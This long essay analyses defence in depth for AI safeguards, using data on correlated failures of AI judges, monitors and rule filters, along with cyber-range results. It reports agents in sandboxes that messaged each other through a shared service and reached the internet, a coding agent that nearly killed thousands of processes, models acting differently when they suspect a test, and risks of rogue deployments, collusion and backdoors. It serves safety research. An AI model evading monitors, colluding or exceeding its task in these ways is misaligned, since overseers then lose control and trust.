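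Skilled labour makes up much of the cost of an exploit, and AI is making that labour cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

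AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, models had beaten a much harder network in every completed run. The network, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find.

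The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own account system. Its defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, protected internal traffic and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The models started without an account and had to gain administrative control of the research section. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they were given only this objective and devised new techniques when they met obstacles.

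The table gives the results reported by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

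The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, that would happen less than one time in twenty, though the result doesn't prove that it always succeeds.

But the network was weaker than its designers intended. Zorz reports that a router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The error could let the models bypass an outer layer in every run, so the results measure the inner layers better than the complete stack. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the patches released in or after September 2026.

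The network's automated software could block some actions, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or tried to expel the intruder. Layers that delay an attack were therefore of little use, for the reason Gregoire gives about the barriers around nuclear sites. A real security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours, but would be less likely to do so within five. A model that had to hide from such a team might also work more slowly or fail.

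The prices in the table cover only the use of the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, which ordinary users cannot do. A criminal would have to get past those safeguards or use another model, which would add to the cost.

Models with downloadable weights could reduce this extra burden, because anyone can run them without the developer's filters. AISI found that these models, which trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in 2025, had narrowed the gap on cyber tasks. It cautioned that this did not show whether they would match the more recent jumps in ability.

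Some targets have held up better. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested how well the model could find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category, Elite. GPT-6 Astra is the older of the two models that solved Zero Energy, so these results do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would do better.

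### Which protections stay expensive

So far, attackers' easier access to skill seems to have hurt poorly defended organisations most. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It said that AI was lowering attackers' costs, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Defenders also benefit as skill becomes easier to obtain. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. Each repair leaves attackers with fewer flaws, but whether exploits become more expensive depends on how many usable flaws remain and how quickly people install the updates.

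A protection can lose much of its value even if nobody finds a new way past it. Suppose an exploit costs $1 million, including $900,000 for experts' time. A second protection that doubles that time raises the cost to $1.9 million. If AI then makes expert work 90% cheaper, the exploit costs $190,000 without the second protection and $280,000 with it. The second protection still doubles the experts' work, but it now adds $90,000 to the attacker's costs instead of $900,000.

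Some protections should lose less value than this. If an attacker's only way to learn a long secret is to send guesses to a rate-limited server, cheap labour does not reduce the number of guesses needed. A protection that removes a necessary step of an attack should also keep more of its value. In both cases, a more capable attacker may still find a way around the obstacle, such as a leak that reveals the secret or a route that does not need the step.

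Apple's system contains both sorts of protection. An AI agent could probably search for the 25 vulnerable sequences of code far more easily than a person could. But an overflow into a neighbouring object will hit a different tag, however easily the attacker found the flaw.

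## What AI safety layers have in common

Apple's engineers knew where their memory allocators were weak, so they could choose tags to cover those weaknesses. To combine AI safeguards in the same way, developers would need to know which conditions defeat each one, and researchers have only begun to identify those conditions.

Dung and Mai circulated an early attempt to answer this question in October 2025 and published it in July 2026. They knew of no earlier study devoted to it. Dung told the magazine Foom that there had "not been much systematic thinking" about what defence in depth means for AI, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had all stated in published documents that they intended to use it.

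### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making a model safe, most of which work by training it. For each technique, they asked whether it might fail under any of these conditions:

- High cost: the technique makes systems so expensive or so much less capable that developers skip it.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden leaps.
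- Early deception: a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their developers.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
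- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in situations that training did not cover.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, dangerous generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another model does some or all of the rating, following written principles | The same as human feedback, plus collusion |
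| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to outperform it | The same as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides, a person picks the winner, and training rewards it | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, dangerous generalisation; high cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and alter it | Early deception, dangerous generalisation |
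| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, then trains them on the combined result | High cost, dangerous generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals | High cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same weaknesses, and human feedback shares all of them except collusion, because it doesn't involve a second model. All three are attractive because they are easy to add to the way companies already train models. But they share so many weaknesses because they all rely on that training process.

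Scientist AI overlaps least with the other techniques. The only condition that definitely applies to it is high cost, which it shares with iterated amplification. High cost keeps developers from using a technique, so a stack that relies on Scientist AI may end up with one fewer layer than planned.

Debate and representation engineering may be the best affordable pair, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that affects both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, but they knew of no highly capable general model trained through debate.

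Some entries in the paper's table are uncertain. The text lists capability jumps as a weakness of Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark there. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither.

The table's entries are reasoned judgements rather than measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. An entry means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so the same table is compatible with very different rates of joint failure. Suppose a condition has a 10% chance of occurring, and two techniques can fail only if it does. If each then fails half the time, independently of the other, both fail 2.5% of the time overall, compared with 0.004% if each fails only 2% of the time.

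There is some experimental evidence that safety techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in a prompt. Human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and training against attacks could all fail to remove a backdoor, even in combination.

### Shared models and training data

*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered guardrails, covers the monitors and filters around a deployed model, which Dung and Mai left out. It states that layers fail together if they share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure. A common cause can defeat every layer at once, as contaminated fuel can stop every engine that runs on it. *SAGE* proves that adding layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the share of cases in which this happens. Developers still have to measure that share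 in a real stack.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. A company that picks the most accurate monitor may therefore get one that shares more of its agent's mistakes.

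Buying the monitor from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied AI judges, models that grade other models' output, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Competitors' judges can share training data and evaluation templates. The two papers may disagree about whether sharing a developer matters because one used multiple-choice questions and the other asked models which of two answers was better.

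Knight and Leveson's result also holds for software written by AI models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a replication in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 programs for the original interceptor problem, and many of the failures coincided. In another study it cites, a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

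Some cases are harder for every model, so correlated errors do not prove that shared training is the cause. Yang describes a study of seven defences against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals) in which nearly all the correlation disappeared once the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty.

Whatever their cause, shared errors do not show up as disagreement between models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if two models approve the same action, their agreement does not reveal whether both are right or both are wrong. The paper also tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers, and harder to detect.

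### Shared text

The same attack can get past two layers that read the same text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a stack that partly avoids this problem. In auto mode, the coding agent Claude Code can act without asking the user to approve each step. A probe scans web pages, files and other outside material before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it detects an attempt to hijack the agent. A classifier checks the agent's riskier actions before they run.

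The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the outside material or the agent's explanations. Instructions in a malicious web page therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and the agent's arguments for a command cannot affect the classifier's decision. But if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier lacks the information to determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

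However, the agent and the classifier were both Claude models, and both read the user's request. In a test on real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed about nine of 52 (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Vague requests presumably misled the agent too, which would make these cases hard for both layers.

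The classifier works in two stages. The second reviews only the actions the first has flagged and can release them, so a dangerous action gets through if either stage approves it, and the two stages therefore do not form a stack. Adding the second stage reduced needless blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

### Shared machines, accounts and staff

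Sandboxes that look separate may depend on the same service. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, describes agents in isolated containers that all got their software from one internal service, many of them with the same login. The agents used the service to leave each other messages and later to reach the internet. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment and is adding separate network controls around each sandbox and around the cluster of machines that hosts them.

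Several monitors may also alert the same people. On 27 June, before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity in one of these evaluations, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second monitor would have added little if the same staff had judged its alarm the same way.

People who review many requests may also become less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

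In Anthropic's counts, the classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. At their overall catch rate, they would have caught about 16. Adding the testers as a second layer would therefore have lowered the miss rate only from 11% to 10.4%. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so people with more at stake might do better.

If fatigue explains the decline, adding a layer that requires more approvals could make the same reviewer worse at handling requests from every other layer.

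### Models that recognise a test

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This can make the test results for several safety layers too favourable at once, because developers judge refusal training by how often a model refuses harmful requests in tests, and may judge a monitor by how well it catches the model's bad behaviour in tests.

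*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes models controlling simulated robots, found signs of such a difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because blatantly dangerous tasks might look more like tests and also be easier to refuse. In one episode, a model concluded that it was in a simulated evaluation and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

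If suspicion did cause the difference, its effect on test results would depend on how often models were suspicious. A model that suspected it was being tested in a fifth of tests, and never in real use, would act unsafely in 36% of tests and 39% of real tasks. If it were suspicious in every test, it would act unsafely in 24% of them. Researchers may also undercount suspicion, because a model can be suspicious without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

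OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a method for limiting the safety claims that developers draw from tests, and predicts that the method will have to keep changing as models do.

### An attacker who makes layers fail together

A reader of Foom's article objected that correlations between failures don't matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The author accepted the criticism.

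The objection holds for correlations measured in ordinary use. Suppose one filter misses requests in a rare language, another misses very long requests, and each kind makes up 5% of harmful requests. If length and language are unrelated, only 0.25% of harmful requests get past both filters, as the multiplication rule predicts. But an attacker who knows both weaknesses can write a long request in the rare language and get past both filters every time.

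Overlap between layers still matters, because an attacker can combine two weaknesses only if a single attack can exploit both and still do harm. Suppose one filter misses requests in a rare language and a second misses only very short requests. If nobody could express the harmful request that briefly in the rare language, the attacker would need another way past the filters. Testers can look for overlap by trying to build attacks that combine known weaknesses.

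The objection also applies less to Dung and Mai's analysis than it would to a correlation from ordinary use. The analysis already includes some intelligent adversaries, because early deception and collusion both involve AI systems working against their safeguards.

### One strong layer or many weak ones

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD, 2025) argues that a single highly secure layer may be better than many weak ones. A government that knows of software flaws not yet public can get past any number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs with very little extra effort. Chris Leong, commenting on the post, compared weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank.

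Extra layers also make a system harder to understand, and they create interactions that attackers can exploit. In memory safety, for example, eleven security tools made programs' call stacks executable.

Whether one strong layer is better than two weaker ones depends partly on how correlated the weaker layers' misses are. Suppose a developer has the budget for either one layer that misses 1.25% of attacks or two that each miss 5%. If the two fail independently, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, so the pair is better. If the correlation between their misses exceeds about 0.21, the single layer is better. Even if the measured correlation is zero, the single layer could be better against an adaptive attacker, who could find attacks that defeat both weaker layers.

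Another commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers use several barriers because even a good one can fail, and that this does not justify weakening any of them. OscarD answered that limited budgets force defenders to choose. But a limited budget can also favour several layers, because each extra dollar spent on one layer usually achieves less than the last.

Defenders can also be wrong about their strongest layer. Suppose its designers calculate that it fails once in a million attacks, but there is a 2% chance they have made a mistake that leaves it useless. The overall chance of failure is then about 2%. Adding a second layer that misses 10% of attacks and does not share the mistake reduces that chance to about 0.2%. OscarD acknowledges that people are bad at proving real systems safe.

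Weak layers can also reveal an attack in progress and give defenders time to respond, a strategy Lohn calls delay. The case for putting everything into one layer is therefore strongest when a single successful attack would be catastrophic and nobody could intervene in time. A mistake about the strong layer would also do the most harm in that situation.

### Where the memory-safety comparison breaks down

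AI safeguards resemble memory-safety defences in that one weakness can undermine several layers. The internal service that OpenAI's containers shared gave agents a way around several barriers at once, much as a single memory leak can reveal two secrets. The two fields are less alike in the guarantees they offer. StickyTags always catches an overflow into a neighbouring object, whereas Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk because it relies on classification.

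Repairing a classifier is also less predictable than fixing a memory error. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. On new attacks, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old version would have missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught.

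AI companies do have some advantages over companies that sell phones or browsers. When a model runs on a company's own computers, the company can monitor, stop and retrain it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI shut down the research model involved and locked away its weights. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning behaviour, and is building tools to stop an evaluation if nobody responds. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it says this in hindsight.

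Companies can also limit the number of attempts. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops relying on the classifier and asks the user to approve actions. A low limit protects a long secret far better than it protects an unreliable classifier, because each attempt on the secret is much less likely to succeed. Three guesses at a 16-bit secret have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. Three attempts against a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions would succeed at least once 43% of the time if they were independent, though retries of the same action probably aren't.

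A company loses most of these advantages once it releases a model's weights.

The system that AI defenders are guarding against may already be running inside their network, a problem with no close equivalent in most memory-safety attacks. Anthropic uses Claude Code internally and reports that auto mode once stopped it from killing processes across about 2,000 groups of containers. In the same session, Claude Code had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

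METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones. The agents could not make these deployments highly robust against security measures, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

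The nearest equivalent in memory safety is an attacker who already controls the kernel. Apple uses a separate monitor to protect memory tags even if the kernel is compromised. OpenAI is similarly adding controls meant to stop agents' workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

OpenAI also uses its own models to search for weaknesses in its research infrastructure. The search may uncover many flaws that OpenAI's agents could exploit, but models with similar training may overlook the same flaws. A flaw that today's models overlook could still be unfixed when a more capable agent starts working inside the network.

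## Measured overlap between AI judges and rule-based filters

Yang studied filters that check an AI agent's actions before they run, such as deleting a database or copying a password into public code, and measured how often the layers miss the same cases. No attacker adapted to the filters during the test, whereas *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) deals with a stack facing an adaptive attacker.

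### One rule layer and four AI judges

Yang's collection held 1,119 labelled actions. A filter should block 560 of them as dangerous, allow 379 and warn about the other 180. All miss rates below are shares of the 560 dangerous actions.

The rule layer is a list of 174 text patterns from AgentTrust, a safety system for AI agents that Yang also developed. The other four layers are AI judges, language models that read a proposed action and return a verdict. Three are Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Any layer can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

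Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). If their failures were independent, about 6 actions (1.1%) would have got past both, but 29 did (5.2%). Opus caught about nine in ten of all the dangerous actions, but only about half of those that Haiku missed.

The rule layer missed 13.4%, more than either of these judges. But only 7 actions (1.3%) got past both the rule layer and Opus, close to the 8 that the multiplication rule predicts. The rule layer caught 52 of Opus's 59 misses, so although it was less accurate than Haiku, it complemented Opus much better.

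### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of layers. If *n* independent layers each miss a share *g* of cases, all of them miss a share *g*ⁿ. Setting this equal to the joint miss rate of a real stack and solving for *n* gives what Yang calls the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product.

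Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so *g* is 59/560. Its logarithm is −2.25, and the logarithm of their joint miss rate, 29/560, is −2.96. Dividing the second logarithm by the first gives 1.32, so the two judges together let through as much as about one and a third independent layers would. The same calculation gives 2.06 for the rule layer and Opus.

A stack whose layers overlap completely scores 1 only if they all have the same miss rate. Suppose one layer misses 1% of cases, another misses 10%, and the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses. The joint miss rate is 1% and *g* is about 3.2%, so the formula gives 1.33, even though the weaker layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the score for complete overlap next to each result as a lower limit.

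The figures so far count an action as caught if a layer sent it to a person. The table uses Yang's stricter count, which treats such an action as missed.

| Stack | Dangerous actions that every layer missed | Equivalent layers | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
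| Rule layer and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The four judges combined let through more dangerous actions than the rule layer combined with any one judge. By the more lenient count, two judges are equivalent to 1.21 to 1.57 layers, while the rule layer and one judge are equivalent to 1.80 to 2.13. The figure for all five layers is very uncertain because it is based on only two actions that all five missed.

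### What a new layer catches

A filter's accuracy when tested alone is a poor predictor of how much it will add to a stack. On the stricter count, the three Claude judges let through 32 dangerous actions. The rule layer caught 28 of them and GPT-5.5 caught 13, although GPT-5.5 had a lower miss rate than the rule layer when each was tested alone.

Yang also tried to improve the rule layer by adding a pack of patterns for cloud services. The pack lowered the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, a relative drop of 20%. But all four judges already blocked nearly all the dangerous actions it newly caught, and no group of three judges had let any of them through. The pack therefore improved the rule layer's own score without making the stack with any three of the judges safer on these cases.

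A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. For each group of three judges, though, it caught two or three dangerous actions that the group had missed.

### Why near-independence is not independence

In Yang's data, the rule layer and the judges missed too few of the same actions to show whether they fail independently. Yang's planned test used the odds ratio, which divides a judge's odds of missing an action when the rule layer also misses it by its odds when the rule layer catches it. An odds ratio of 1 means independence. To pass, a pair's odds ratio had to be clearly between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four pairs passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with odds ratios from 0.31 to 10.

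The rule layer also had an advantage on most of the cases, all of which came from the AgentTrust project. The developers had tuned the rules on 300 of them. For another 630, they added a rule whenever a case exposed a gap and then kept the case in the collection. The rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in these two groups.

The remaining 189 cases covered areas such as cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains, which the standard rules do not target. The rule layer missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in these cases. Even if it failed independently of a judge, it would let through about half of what the judge missed. An attacker who knew the rules could get more through by writing actions that matched none of them.

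Yang then tested the rule layer and the Claude judges on risky command-line snippets that another team had collected. Every layer missed most of the 558 snippets used in the comparison. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rule layer paired with a judge scored 0.43–0.49, compared with 0.86–1.10 in the main test. Pairs of judges scored 0.11–0.19. Pairing a judge with the rule layer therefore still produced less overlap than pairing two judges, but the difference was smaller than in the main test.

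Some of the overlap between judges probably arises because certain actions are hard for any judge, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. To estimate how much, Yang scored each action by the share of other layers that missed it. Hard cases accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers went into the score and how Yang counted reviews. The rest may come from blind spots that the judges share, but the data do not establish that. A developer who replaces one judge with another trained differently might avoid shared blind spots, but the new judge could still miss the hard cases.

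### Referrals to a person and unannounced model changes

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer, while the other four layers each sent between 2 and 17. If the reviewer stops all 47, GPT-5.5's miss rate is 1.4%, by far the lowest of the five layers. If nobody reviews them, its miss rate is 9.8%, which is typical of the five layers.

Yang lists five conclusions as reversed by this choice. Counting referrals as catches favoured GPT-5.5 in all five. For example, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 dangerous actions that the three Claude judges had missed, but 8 of those were referrals. Some of the five conclusions did not fully reverse. In one, the apparent benefit of pairing judges from different companies only halved.

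Which count is right depends on the reviewer, and Yang's study did not include one. If reviewers mostly approved dangerous commands, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the stricter count would be much more accurate.

Another problem was that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches of cases for which Yang had requested Claude Opus 5. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the response field that named the model. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the unfamiliar areas but only 32% of those in the group used for tuning. Comparing Opus's results on the two groups would therefore have partly meant comparing two models.

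Yang had planned to analyse only the answers from whichever version of Opus answered the most batches, but dropped that rule because it would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions. The correlation with the rule layer's misses was close to zero for both versions.

Miss rates changed far more than overlap did. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and wrongly blocked or flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. In Yang's repeat of the test, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but raised 76 false alarms. An older set of results, also recorded as coming from Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms, so the results depended on how Yang ran the test as well as on the model version. In the repeat, two judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers on the stricter count, and the rule layer with a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18. A developer could probably rely on an old estimate of overlap for longer than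 on an old miss rate.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured overlap in a larger panel of nine models from seven model families. In the main task, which was unrelated to safety, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. By that standard, individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

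Kohli borrowed a formula from survey research, where interviewing several members of one household gives less information than interviewing the same number of strangers. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Every judge counts in full when *φ* is 0, and the whole panel counts as one judge when *φ* is 1. The average correlation among Kohli's nine judges was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. A panel of five had 1.96. Adding judges cannot raise the number above 1/*φ*, about 2.6, unless they lower the average correlation.

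Rewording the question, reversing the order of the possible answers and making the models' output more random hardly changed the panel's number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.94. The panel had between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on two other sets of language questions and on a test of choosing the better of two answers.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, multiplying their error rates would give an expected count of about 0.04 pairs. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong answer. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently.

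Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the overlap, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

### Voting and blocking

Kohli's panel decides by vote, so it can be wrong even when several judges are right. A safety stack usually blocks an attack if any one layer catches it, so judges that perform poorly as a panel can still be useful as layers in a stack, even if they make the same errors.

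The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, so the other eight judges added almost nothing. On the two other sets of language questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Suppose each wrong answer were a missed attack and one correct judge were enough to stop an attack. The best judge alone would miss 28.2% of attacks, while all nine together would miss 5.1%. Using all nine instead of the best one would therefore cut successful attacks by more than four-fifths, even though the nine would count as only about 2.6 layers by Yang's formula.

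*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar contrast among 15 models answering legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. But all 15 models got the same question wrong only 1.6% of the time.

In a legal exam, a correct answer from one of 15 models helps only if you can tell which model is right. A safety stack avoids this problem by blocking an action whenever any layer flags it, but it also blocks every harmless action that any layer flags by mistake.

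Effective votes cannot replace a count of joint misses, because they use only the average correlation between pairs of judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates that its panel of ten judges is equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, but warns that this figure does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, every model was wrong on the same question 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations predicted.

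### Whether a judge from another company helps

Most of the evidence suggests that buying the second judge from a different company does little to reduce overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by only about 2 percentage points, and by about 7 in a separate comparison of 349 models. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

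Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are, adjusting for accuracy because two accurate models will often agree simply by both being right. Their score is the agreement between two models beyond what chance would produce, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

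Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%. A monitor that resembles the agent it watches may likewise approve more of the agent's mistakes.

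Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges based on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli's three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the strongest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

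Yang also tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On the stricter count, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 together provided 1.26 layers, no better than two Claude judges. Other pairs that included GPT-5.5 had scored slightly higher than the Claude pairs, but GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an old run with no record of the date or exact version. Yang therefore reports no advantage from mixing judges from different companies.

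Using models from different families may make their errors less correlated without much reducing how often they both miss the same problem, because that rate depends only partly on correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested probes on 15 models, with the probes trained in two ways. With the first training method, average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

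The most encouraging result for combining models from different companies comes from a small study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). It planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85.

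The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two different models. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had missed errors independently, both would have missed about 54, but they both missed 65. Song's comparison uses the best of three Claude runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the figures could easily change in a repeat.

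*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) helps explain why a company's name is a poor guide to shared errors. Its researchers expected a checker from another model family to share fewer errors with the original judge, but it did not. Across six arrangements, the gain from adding a second stage ranged from 3 percentage points, where its errors overlapped most with the judge's, to 10 points, where they overlapped least. Six arrangements are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matches Yang's finding that a layer's value depends on which cases it gets wrong.

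### Other ways to make errors differ

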